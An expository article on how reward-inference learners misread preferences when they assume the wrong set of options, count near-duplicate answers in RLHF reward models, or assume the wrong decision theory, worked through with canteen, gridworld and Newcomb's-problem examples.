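| What the person does | Assumed options | What the choice stands for |
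|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two robot paths | The two paths | The chosen path |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path the person could have shown | The demonstrated path |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the robot can handle | Any path that fits the instruction |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past actions that lead to that state |

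The learner sees the full set of options only when the person compares two paths. With other kinds of feedback, it has to imagine the options the person didn't choose, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may imagine them wrongly. For example, a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving. It can infer that the person wants it to go somewhere, because someone who wanted it to stay put would have said that instead. This inference holds only if the person could have given that other instruction. Similarly, leaving a robot switched on is evidence of approval only if the person could have reached the switch.

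### One lunch, three menus

Suppose a canteen sells three lunches, and a customer values the good one at 2, the bad one at 1 and the worse one at 0. The good lunch has sold out, so the customer chooses between the other two and takes the bad one. The learner considers only two rewards, R and −R, starts with each equally likely, and knows that λ = 1.

| Assumed menu | Chance of taking "bad" under R | Chance under −R | Probability of −R after one choice | After five |
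|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, worse (the real menu) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Good, bad | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Good, bad, worse | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the correct menu, the learner assigns R a probability of 0.73 after one choice. If it wrongly assumes that the customer turned down the good lunch, it assigns that probability to −R instead, and after five identical choices it is almost certain of −R. This happens even though the learner has the correct noise model and the true reward is among its candidates. If the menu were also correct, the customer's strict preference would eventually rule out −R. Because the menu is wrong, the same preference counts as evidence for −R, and more data makes the error worse.

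A careless customer might reveal the learner's mistake. If the customer follows the softmax formula, there is a 79% chance that at least one of five choices is "worse", an option to which a learner that assumes only good and bad assigns zero probability. A customer who always takes the better lunch never provides this evidence.

### Five kinds of error

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this problem systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

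Freedman and colleagues sort errors by two properties. The first is whether the option with the highest true reward, in either the real or the assumed set, was available to the person. The second is whether the assumed set leaves out real options, adds unavailable ones, or does both. This gives five classes rather than six, because if the best option was unavailable, the assumed set must have added it and so can't only leave options out. They exclude cases where the person does something outside the assumed set, since the robot can then detect its error and fall back on a safe behaviour.

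They tested the classes on four 20 × 20 grids containing patches of lava. A robot starts in the top left corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right. The reward is a weighted sum of lava, reaching the goal and time spent. The robot is given the goal's weight, which is 2, but has to infer the other two from one demonstration.

For each grid, Freedman and colleagues listed every path that is optimal for at least one candidate reward, then randomly drew real and assumed sets from this list. They drew six pairs per class on each grid, for a total of 24 runs per class. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in the real set, and the robot inferred the reward by applying the softmax formula to the assumed set. The robot then took the best path for its average inferred reward.

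Regret is how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the agent's real set of options. It can be negative, because a robot that knows the real set can still form a mistaken belief about the reward, and assuming the wrong set sometimes happens to make that belief more accurate.

| Class | Was the best option available? | Error in the assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
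| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds unavailable options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds unavailable options | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to how well the robot did. B3 has a high mean because of a few runs with very large regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about twelve times the value of reaching the goal, and it accounts for half of the class's mean. Without it, the mean would be about 1.07. These 24 runs are therefore weak evidence of how harmful B3 errors typically are, but they show that the harm can be very large.

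### When errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if three conditions hold. First, the person makes the same choice from the real set as from the assumed one. Second, each pair of real and assumed sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped. Third, the robot uses the softmax formula with a fixed β and then maximises expected reward.

To see why, suppose the person would choose the same path from either of two sets, X and Y. If X is real and the robot assumes Y, its regret is the score it would get by assuming X minus the score it gets by assuming Y. If Y is real and the robot assumes X, the demonstration is the same, so the regret is the same difference with its sign flipped. Because the two situations are equally likely, the regrets cancel on average.

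Swapping the sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error, which is why their regrets in the table are equal and opposite. Swapping the sets in an A3 error gives another A3 error, so the regrets within that class cancel each other. The proof fails for B2 and B3 because the person would choose differently if the missing best option became available.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the finding as showing that no losses occur in some specific cases. The theorem is weaker, since it allows large losses as long as equally large gains balance them. It gives no guarantee for a robot whose errors are all in the same direction.

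A false belief about the person's options can help the robot learn what the person prefers. In an A2 error, the robot believes the person rejected some paths that were never available. But the person did have the best path and would have rejected the others anyway, so the robot's conclusion about the person's preferences is still correct.

### How the chosen option comes to look like the worst

In all three A classes, the person takes the best option in both the real set and the assumed set. In B2, the assumed set contains options better than the one taken, but also everything the person really rejected. Only in B3 can the learner add better options and also leave out all the worse ones, as in the lunch menu of good and bad.

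In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the person can choose between only two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The true reward penalises both lava and time. If the robot assumes a B2 set, it correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, but it also infers that they like long journeys, because the set includes shorter paths with the same amount of lava that they appear to have rejected. If it assumes a B3 set in which the chosen path is the longest and has the most lava, it infers that the person wants the longest journey and the most lava possible.

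A learner that assumes optimal choice would react differently to the two classes. If it assumes the only options were good and bad, the customer's choice of bad rules out R and fits −R perfectly. If it assumes all three lunches were available, the choice fits neither reward, so the learner can detect that something is wrong. A softmax learner can't detect the error this way because it can attribute any choice to noise.

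The rule about B3 has one exception, when the person has only one option. There are then no rejected options for a B2 set to include, so the chosen option can again be the worst. This applies to the shopper who noticed one pack of peanuts and to the mouse behind the shut door.

### Should the learner assume too many options?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming a large set may be safer, because it makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. This is a sensible way to avoid the worst case in their experiments, but the evidence that A2 errors help is weak. The mean gain across 24 runs was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero given the standard deviation of 0.49.

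The advice can fail, as it did in their fifth grid. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, as someone might who takes "goal" to mean "end". The robot also considered a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. Because the person had overlooked this path, they demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot had made the recommended kind of error, assuming too many options, but its regret was 0.67, worse than the average for B2.

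The learner can also favour −R when the chosen option isn't the worst, if it assumes attractive options that the customer never had. Suppose it adds a fourth lunch, worth 3, to the assumed menu of good, bad and worse, while the customer still takes bad from the real menu of bad and worse. The learner gives −R a probability of 0.73 after one choice and 0.99 after five, just as it did with the menu of good and bad. When rewards are evenly spaced, as they are here, it favours −R whenever the chosen lunch is in the lower half of the assumed menu.

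The problem gets worse if the customer makes mistakes. The learner that assumed all three lunches were available kept the probability of −R at 0.5 only because the customer always took the bad lunch. A softmax customer takes the worse one 27% of the time, and a single such choice raises that probability to 0.88. Ten visits typically include about three such choices, which give odds of roughly 400 to 1 in favour of −R. Freedman and colleagues' simulated people never made mistakes, so their experiments couldn't reveal this problem.

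Considering more candidate rewards doesn't necessarily help. If the learner can assign any reward to each lunch, it can explain why nobody buys the good lunch by giving that lunch the lowest reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) warns of this in travel research, where a flexible reward can make an unavailable option look unattractive. Analysts of route choice rarely know which routes a driver considered. Some generate a list of plausible routes, which can bias the results unless they correct for how they made it. Others model the journey as a series of choices at junctions, which avoids the list but treats every feasible route as available to the driver. If a driver doesn't know about a shortcut, the analyst may infer from such a model that the driver dislikes it.

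The learner would do better to find out what the options were. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot could look for implausible combinations of options and behaviour, then check its assumed options with the person. In the canteen, the learner could notice that nobody takes the good lunch. Under −R, a softmax customer would still take it 9% of the time, so 32 visits in which nobody took it would be surprising under either reward. The learner could then ask whether the good lunch was on sale.

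### Near-duplicate options

Softmax learners have a separate problem with large action sets, even when every option is real. Suppose a walker can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and has no preference. With one path on each side, the softmax formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If we list two more paths on the right that differ from the first by a few centimetres, there are four equally good options, and the probability of going left falls to 0.25 even though the walker has no new reason to go right.

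*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model in which similar paths share influence instead of each counting in full. In a user study, this model explained people's behaviour better than the softmax formula did. The improvement depends on a good measure of which paths people regard as similar.

Near-duplicates also distort what a learner infers. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner assumes that one side is better by 1 unit but doesn't know which. With one path on each side, seeing the agent walk right once leads the learner to assign a probability of 0.73 to the right being better. With three paths on the right, the same walk leads to a probability of only 0.63, because the learner expects more walks to the right whichever side is better. A walk to the left would lead to a probability of 0.81 that the left is better.

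Over many walks, this can reverse the preference. Suppose the walker really prefers the right by 1 unit, treats all the paths there as one option, and so goes right 73% of the time. If the learner counts n separate paths on the right, the gap it infers is

1 − log n

This is −0.10 with three paths and −1.30 with ten, so the learner concludes that the walker prefers the left. The sign flips once the number of duplicates exceeds the odds of going right, which are 2.7 to 1. The learner knows every option and has a correct reward available, but it wrongly assumes that people treat each variant as a separate option.

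### Tests with language models

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The reward model usually relies on the softmax formula, under which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two answers doesn't depend on which other answers are available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

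Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give an example where the formula fails. If half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, the formula correctly gives "dog" a probability of one half when the other answer is "cat". If we add "feline" as a third answer, the probability of "dog" falls to one third, even though half of people still prefer dogs.

One experiment on this problem used answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the human judges, and was told to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it saw one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

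Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 800 choices of each kind and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. After training on pairs, it predicted about 70% of the judges' choices and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. After training on sets of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher. The formula for the walker predicts this reversal, since odds of 70 to 30 imply a gap of 0.85 in favour of GPT-4, and subtracting log 3 leaves −0.25.

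The experiment used a single question and simulated judges, although Xu and colleagues report similar results for other questions. Standard RLHF avoids this failure because it compares answers in pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could also convert a choice among four answers into several pairwise choices, but warn that this might have other flaws.

Pairwise comparisons don't entirely remove the problem when people have different tastes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies a standard method that fits one reward to everyone's pairwise choices. Earlier work showed that this method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data, so duplicating one answer gives extra weight to comparisons against it.

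Suppose answer A beats B 60% of the time and ties with C, while B beats C 65% of the time. A's average against the other two is 55% and B's is 52.5%, so A ranks first. If we add an exact copy of C, A's average falls to 53.3% and B's rises to 56.7%, so B ranks first even though no one's preferences have changed. A group with mixed tastes can produce these percentages, but a single softmax chooser can't, because if A ties with C and B beats C, then B must beat A.

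Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, and prove that near-duplicates then have little effect on the learned reward. They compared this weighted method with the standard one on language models' answers to one prompt, with language models as judges. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than the weighted method's.

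### Do people allow for the options?

People often infer each other's preferences from their choices, and they can take the rejected options into account when told what they were. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) showed participants 47 choices between bundles of items and asked them to rank how strongly each choice suggested a liking for item X. Participants ranked choosing X alone over A, B, C and D as the strongest evidence. Choosing a bundle of X, A, B and C over D alone was weak evidence, since most people would take four items over one. A model that inverts the softmax formula predicted these judgements.

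In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave the same 47 choices to language models. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. Both studies listed every option, so neither tested what happens when the observer has to guess them.

Observers may find some limits on a choice harder to recognise than others. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016), children saw someone take the worse of two toys. Five- and six-year-olds took account of physical obstacles to reaching the better toy, but had difficulty when the person's knowledge limited the choice. Adults allowed for both. The robot in the peanut example fails in the same way as the children, because the shopper could reach the cheaper pack but hadn't noticed it.

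Adults also make mistakes about the number of options. The more options someone has, the more likely they are to find one they really like. If liking is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the best of two options averages 0.67 and the best of ten averages 0.91. In six experiments with 10,092 American adults, *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others’ Preferences* found that people consistently underestimated this effect when judging how much others liked what they chose. Participants knew that the number of options matters but typically didn't think about it.

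Beidi Hu, discussing the research for Chicago Booth, applies it to two-candidate elections. A vote for one candidate may be mainly a rejection of the other, but an observer who forgets that voters had only two options may mistake it for strong support and conclude that voters are more divided than they are.

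## What does a learner conclude from one-boxing in Newcomb's problem?

A learner that knows exactly which options an agent had can still infer the reverse of the agent's preferences if it is wrong about how the agent compares those options. Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about how an agent should compare its options. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses what an inverse reinforcement learner would conclude from watching someone face the problem.

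The agent can take box A alone (one-boxing) or take both box A and box B (two-boxing). Box B always holds $1,000. Box A holds $1,000,000 if a near-perfect predictor expected the agent to take A alone, and nothing otherwise. The predictor fills box A or leaves it empty before the agent chooses.

| | Box A is full | Box A is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take A alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

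Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. Yet people who take only A nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

### How decision theories rate the two choices

A decision theory is a rule for rating acts, given what an agent wants and believes. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it causes. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box A, so the agent uses the same probability p that A is full whichever act it considers. Its expected winnings in dollars are

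A alone: p × 1,000,000

Both: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every p, so a causal agent that wants money takes both.

Evidential decision theory rates an act by what one should expect given that the agent chooses it. Taking A alone is good news about box A, because the predictor probably saw it coming. If the predictor is right with probability q whichever act the agent chooses, the expected winnings are

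A alone: q × 1,000,000

Both: (1 − q) × 1,001,000 + q × 1,000 = (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

With q = 0.99, these come to $990,000 and $11,000, so an evidential agent that wants money takes A alone. It does so whenever q × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, or q > 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, derives the same threshold. The two theories therefore disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold rises if the prizes are closer in size, reaching 0.55 if a full box A holds only ten times as much as box B.

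*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes another rule, under which the agent asks what its decision procedure should output, given that the prediction depends on the same procedure. An agent whose procedure outputs "take A alone" usually finds A full, so an agent that follows this rule and wants money also one-boxes.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the causal rating of an act d as E[U | do(D = d)] and the evidential rating as E[U | D = d], where U is the agent's utility, D is its decision, and "do" means that something outside the situation sets the decision to d. A decision set from outside gives no evidence about the agent, and so none about the prediction. In their version of the functional rating, the outside change is made to the rule that produces the decision, which also changes the prediction.

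Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that this unusual problem rewards irrationality. The learner needs to know which theory the agent follows, but it doesn't need to settle the dispute.

### What the post's learner infers

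Suppose the agent wants money, follows functional decision theory and takes only A. The learner in the LessWrong post assumes that the agent chooses optimally. To make the argument exact, let the reward be w times the money the agent receives. A positive w means the agent wants more money, a negative w means it wants less, and w = 0 means it doesn't care how much it gets.

If the learner treats the contents of box A as fixed, taking A alone is worth 1,000w less than taking both, so one-boxing is optimal only if w is zero or negative. The learner therefore excludes the true reward from the consistent set but keeps the reversed reward. The same learner gets the right answer for a two-boxer that wants money and follows causal decision theory.

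The one-boxer's strict preference would exclude −R if the learner's model of choice were correct, but this learner, a causal theorist, reads it as a preference for being $1,000 poorer. Seeing the agent find $1,000,000 in box A doesn't change this inference, because a causal theorist also expects someone who takes A alone to find that amount. The learner can still infer that the agent dislikes money because it believes that the agent could have left with $1,001,000.

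The post then adds a third action, doing nothing, which pays $0. If the learner believes A might be full, taking A alone is worth p × 1,000,000 × w and doing nothing is worth zero, so one-boxing can be optimal only if w is zero or positive. This rules out the reversed reward, but the learner still can't conclude that the agent wants money, because the agent left $1,000 behind.

According to the post, a naive learner in effect assumes causal decision theory, though this depends on how the learner represents states. The source of the learner's transition probabilities also matters. MacDermott and colleagues explain that evidential ratings require only records of what happened to similar agents, while causal ratings require something like a randomised experiment in which the predictor couldn't foresee the assigned actions.

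A learner that fills in its transition table by counting past players' winnings finds that taking A alone led to $1,000,000 in 99% of cases and taking both led to $1,001,000 in 1%. It treats these frequencies as the actions' effects and correctly infers that a one-boxer wants money. But it also infers that a two-boxer wants less money, which is the post's error in reverse. If the learner instead treats "A is full" and "A is empty" as separate states, two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each, and the post's argument applies. Researchers have had little reason to notice the difference between these two models. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues observe in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that such problems have been largely absent from the reinforcement learning literature, although decision theorists have studied them at length.

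### Why the third action is a warning

Ruling out both directions leaves only a constant reward, though the post doesn't say this. By the formulas above, leaving $1,000 behind requires w ≤ 0 and taking A instead of nothing requires w ≥ 0, so w = 0. The learner therefore concludes that the agent doesn't care whether it gets a million dollars.

This is still a wrong answer, but it is a suspicious one. An indifferent agent might do anything, so it would be a coincidence if it kept taking A alone, and hardly anyone is indifferent to a million dollars. A learner that ends up here has good reason to doubt its model of choice. With two actions it gets no such hint, because "wants less money" gives a strict reason for one-boxing. ("Do nothing" helps here because the agent declines it, not because it serves as an anchor.)

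A learner that allows for noise reaches a slightly different conclusion. With money measured in thousands of dollars, λ = 1, p = 0.5 and two actions, a causal softmax learner gives one-boxing a probability of 1/(1 + exp(w)), which approaches 1 as w becomes more negative. The learner therefore infers that an agent that always takes A alone hates money intensely.

With "do nothing" added, the probability of one-boxing becomes

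exp(500w)/(1 + exp(500w) + exp(501w))

The likelihood of one-boxing is largest, at 0.496, when w is about 0.012. The learner can now attribute the loss of $1,000 to error, so it correctly infers that the agent wants money. But it underestimates how strongly, concluding that $1,000 hardly matters to the agent, though half a million dollars does.

A learner that checks its predictions can still tell that the model fits badly. Suppose ten agents of the same kind each play once and all take A alone. Even under the best w, the chance of this is less than one in a thousand. The learner should observe ten agents once each rather than one agent ten times, because an agent that expects to play again might one-box to influence later predictions, which even causal decision theory could recommend.

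### When the learner doesn't know the decision theory

A more careful learner could admit that it doesn't know which theory the agent follows, and consider pairs of a theory and a reward. The post doesn't work this case out, but the answer follows from the definitions. Assume that the agent chooses optimally, that its reward is w times money, and that it believes the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. Flipping the sign of w reverses each theory's ranking of the actions, which gives the following choices:

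| Decision theory | Reward | Choice from two actions | Choice with "do nothing" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Wants money | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Causal | Wants less money | A alone | Nothing |
| Evidential | Wants money | A alone | A alone |
| Evidential | Wants less money | Both boxes | Nothing |
| Either | Indifferent | Any | Any |

With two actions, one-boxing fits a causal agent that wants less money or an evidential agent that wants more. Two-boxing fits a causal agent that wants more or an evidential agent that wants less. A learner that allows for either theory no longer rules out the true reward, but it can't rule out −R either, whichever choice the agent makes. If it starts with all four pairs of theory and reward equally likely and sets indifference aside, its odds on the sign of the reward remain even after it observes the choice.

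Causal and evidential decision theory rank one-boxing and two-boxing in opposite orders, so switching the theory and flipping the reward together leave the predicted action unchanged. Flipping the signs of both R and λ likewise left the softmax agent's behavior unchanged. Mindermann and Armstrong study the general case of this ambiguity, in which the agent's rationality is unknown, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

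The third action, taking neither box, breaks the symmetry because both theories rank it last for an agent that wants money and first for one that wants less. If we exclude indifference, an agent that takes any box therefore wants money, and the boxes it takes show which theory it follows. If it takes neither box, the learner can infer that it wants less money but not which theory it follows.

One row holds only if A might be full. If a causal agent that wants less money were certain that A was empty, it could either take A alone or do nothing, since both would bring in $0. The reversed reward would then be consistent with one-boxing even with three actions. A predictor that is not quite perfect prevents this, because it occasionally fills A for an agent that was going to do nothing.

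If the agent believes that the predictor's accuracy q is below 0.5005, evidential and causal theory favor the same action. The learner can then infer the sign of the reward from the agent's choice between the two actions, concluding that a two-boxer wants money and a one-boxer doesn't, without knowing which theory the agent uses.

The assumption that reward is proportional to money mainly affects the evidential rows. A causal agent takes both boxes for any reward that rises with money, but an evidential agent weighs a likely million against a likely thousand, so its choice depends on how much more it values the million. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal doubts this, but suppose someone does take both at 60% and takes A alone at 99%. If reward is proportional to money, an evidential agent that wants money would take A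 alone in both cases, since at 60% it expects $600,000 from A and $401,000 from both.

Two-boxing fits an evidential agent whose reward flattens out as the money increases. Suppose $1,000 is worth k times as much to the agent as $1,000,000, and another $1,000 on top of a million adds nothing. With a 60% accurate predictor, the agent takes both boxes when 0.4 + 0.6k > 0.6, or k > 1/3. With a 99% accurate predictor, k would have to exceed about 0.99. So an evidential agent that wants money can two-box with a near-perfect predictor, but only if it values $1,000 almost as much as $1,000,000.

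### Other rewards that fit

The third action determines the sign of w because the learner considers only rewards that always rise or always fall as money increases. A wider hypothesis space would bring the ambiguity back.

Suppose the reward is 1 for leaving with exactly $1,000,000 and 0 for any other sum. A causal agent with this reward expects p from taking A alone and nothing from the other two actions, so it one-boxes. An evidential agent whose reward peaks at exactly $1,000 takes both boxes, because it expects to end up with $1,000 that way. Each choice again fits both theories. These rewards also lead to different choices elsewhere. For example, the causal one-boxer would take $1,000,000 over $2,000,000 if offered either sum with no predictor involved.

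The learner can conclude even less if rewards can depend on the act itself. For example, an agent might like money but feel greedy when it takes both boxes. A causal agent that wants money will take A alone if one-boxing carries a bonus worth more than $1,000 to it. A causal agent that dislikes money will also take A alone if the bonus outweighs the expected p × $1,000,000. So if the learner doesn't know the bonus, w can be any number.

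A learner should allow for rewards such as one for not being greedy, even if they seem contrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that outcomes must include everything relevant to the choice. If an agent dislikes risk, the risk an act creates is part of its outcome. Someone who cares about not being greedy also has a real preference, and a learner that excludes it will misread that person.

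Act-dependent rewards can also arise in machines. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers a machine that chooses actions to maximise a score from an overseer. Suppose the overseer wants money and sees which boxes the machine takes but not their contents. If the overseer scores each act by the expected winnings given that act, and the predictor is 90% accurate, one-boxing scores 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. The machine's action causes its score, so even a machine that follows causal theory takes only A.

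This machine is a causal agent whose reward depends on its act, and the machine and overseer together behave like an evidential agent that wants money. Both descriptions are true, so further observations of the choice cannot rule out either one. If the overseer instead sees the winnings and scores them, the machine's own decision theory determines what it does, and a causal machine takes both boxes.

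A learner may also mistake evidential reasoning for kindness. Suppose two agents that reason identically play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A selfish evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate too. A causal learner sees an agent give up 1 point to give its twin 2 more. If the learner's candidate rewards include the twin's points, it can conclude that the agent values each of the twin's points at least half as much as one of its own.

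### When neither theory is right

Functional and evidential agents behave alike in Newcomb's original problem, so a learner that considers only the causal and evidential theories can correctly conclude that a functional one-boxer wants money. The learner fails in a variant where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills A only if it expects the agent to take A alone on seeing the million there. An evidential agent that wants money and sees the million takes both boxes, because it already knows what is in A and its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. A functional agent still takes A alone, because the predictor fills the box for agents that follow that rule.

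With two actions, the learner now sees no ambiguity that would suggest a mistake. Under both of its theories, apart from indifference, the only reward consistent with leaving a visible $1,000 behind is the reversed one, in which the agent wants less money. Adding "do nothing" again leaves only indifference. This result is a more useful warning than before, because the learner can infer from it that neither of its theories is right.

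Observing the agent in a second problem doesn't necessarily tell the learner which pair of decision theory and reward it has. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people likely to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. *Functional Decision Theory* sets the value of smoking at $1,000 and the value of avoiding death from cancer at $1,000,000. On the usual account, a causal agent smokes, and an evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. If we count these benefits as money, a causal agent that wants more money and an evidential agent that wants less both take both boxes and smoke. A causal agent that wants less money and an evidential agent that wants more both take A alone and abstain.

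An agent that takes A alone and smokes fits none of these four pairs. Its choices fit a functional agent that wants money, and *Functional Decision Theory* argues that such an agent does best across the two problems.

### What the agent believes about the predictor

The table also assumes that the learner knows how the agent thinks the predictor works. For an evidential agent, the relevant accuracy is the one it expects given everything it knows, which can differ from the predictor's record. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game-show oracle who is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a philosophy graduate student whose classmates scoff at one-boxing, and the oracle asked her only about her studies. Neal points out that, before deciding, she can work out that the oracle expected her to take both boxes and that box A is therefore empty. Even evidential theory then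 recommends taking both. A learner that assumes evidential theory and an accuracy of 99% would conclude from that choice that she wants to avoid money.

Some philosophers think that most evidential agents are in a similar position. Ellery Eells argued that an agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction, so an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about box A from its choice and should take both boxes, like a causal agent. Critics reply that agents don't always know their own beliefs and desires this well. To the extent that Eells is right, evidential two-boxers can want money, and a learner that uses the table to interpret their choice will get the sign of their reward for money wrong.

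The causal rows can also change. Neal argues that present-day methods could predict choices moderately well, for example by sorting people into groups that tend to choose differently, but that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, someone deciding what to do can't tell whether they are the real player or the simulated one, whose choice determines what goes into box A.

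Suppose a causal agent wants the real player to get as much money as possible, and assigns probability s to being the simulation. Taking A alone gains the player $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so one-boxing is better when s is above about one in a thousand. In that case, causal and evidential theory agree that an agent that wants money takes A alone, and the learner can infer the sign of w from two actions. The near-perfect predictor in the LessWrong post might use such a simulation. If so, a causal learner that understood this, and knew that the agent did too, would correctly conclude that the one-boxer wants money.

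## Do the proposed repairs for Newcomb-style cases work?

A learner that assumes causal decision theory can conclude that a one-boxer who wants money prefers less of it. *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* discusses six ways to prevent this and raises doubts about all of them. Some work better than the post suggests, mostly when the learner combines them or observes the agent making a different choice.

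### Counting long-run gains

One-boxers end up richer, so the learner could infer what agents want from what they earn over many rounds. The post objects that the agent is choosing only whether to leave box B behind, not what kind of agent to be. We can also test the idea on machines whose reward we know because someone programmed it.

Bell and colleagues analyse a version with smaller prizes, where the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent one-boxes but can't foresee each individual choice. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing always pays 5 more. The average payoff per round is

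p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so an agent does best by always one-boxing, which earns 10. But many reinforcement learning programs estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. Whatever p is, two-boxing pays 5 more on average. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps trying both actions and settles on a policy, that policy must be two-boxing, which earns 5. (A program that stops exploring early can get stuck on one-boxing, to its benefit.)

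A learner that judged this program by its long-run gains would infer that it prefers less reward, because it earns 5 when it could have earned 10. With this repair, the learner therefore infers the right preferences for one-boxers but the wrong ones for some two-boxers.

The program's behaviour also depends on how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor foresees each action with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, and past winnings then favour one-boxing. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that unmodified reinforcement learning algorithms reached the maximum-expected-utility answer to Newcomb's problem, which on the usual calculation is one-boxing. So two machines with the same reward and algorithm can make opposite choices if their predictors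 work differently.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives a similar problem in which an agent that takes the first of two actions with probability p earns 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4 on average. This average rises from 0.25 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 1. An agent that tries to minimise regret, meaning how much better the actions it didn't take would have done, has to choose p = 0 and so earns the least.

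Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does better. It maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of hypotheses and finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose running agents through many environments that simulate them and respond to what they would do. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to score well on average. If so, long-run gains in such environments depend on both the agent's goals and how well it reflects on itself.

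### Treating the choice as one between dispositions

The post's last suggestion is to change the action set. The learner assumes that the agent chose whether to be someone who one-boxes, so the options are now policies. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000, so a one-boxer clearly wants money. However, according to the post, this feels like assuming functional decision theory.

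The assumption is actually a little weaker. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish "updateful" theories, which evaluate an act given what the agent has observed, from "updateless" ones, which evaluate a whole decision rule and ignore the observation. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory each have an updateless version, and all three one-box, even when both boxes are transparent. But redefining the options as decision rules isn't enough, because in the transparent problem an agent that compares rules after seeing the million still does best by taking both boxes. The learner also has to assume that the agent ignores what it saw.

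This is false of an ordinary causal agent. If such an agent wants money and takes both boxes, the learner sees it pass up the better policy and infers the reversed reward. It is also unclear whether most agents ever made the choice that the learner assumes they made. Neal discusses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's proposal that the decision comes before the prediction even if the agent has never considered the question, because later thought only reveals a view the agent already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion.

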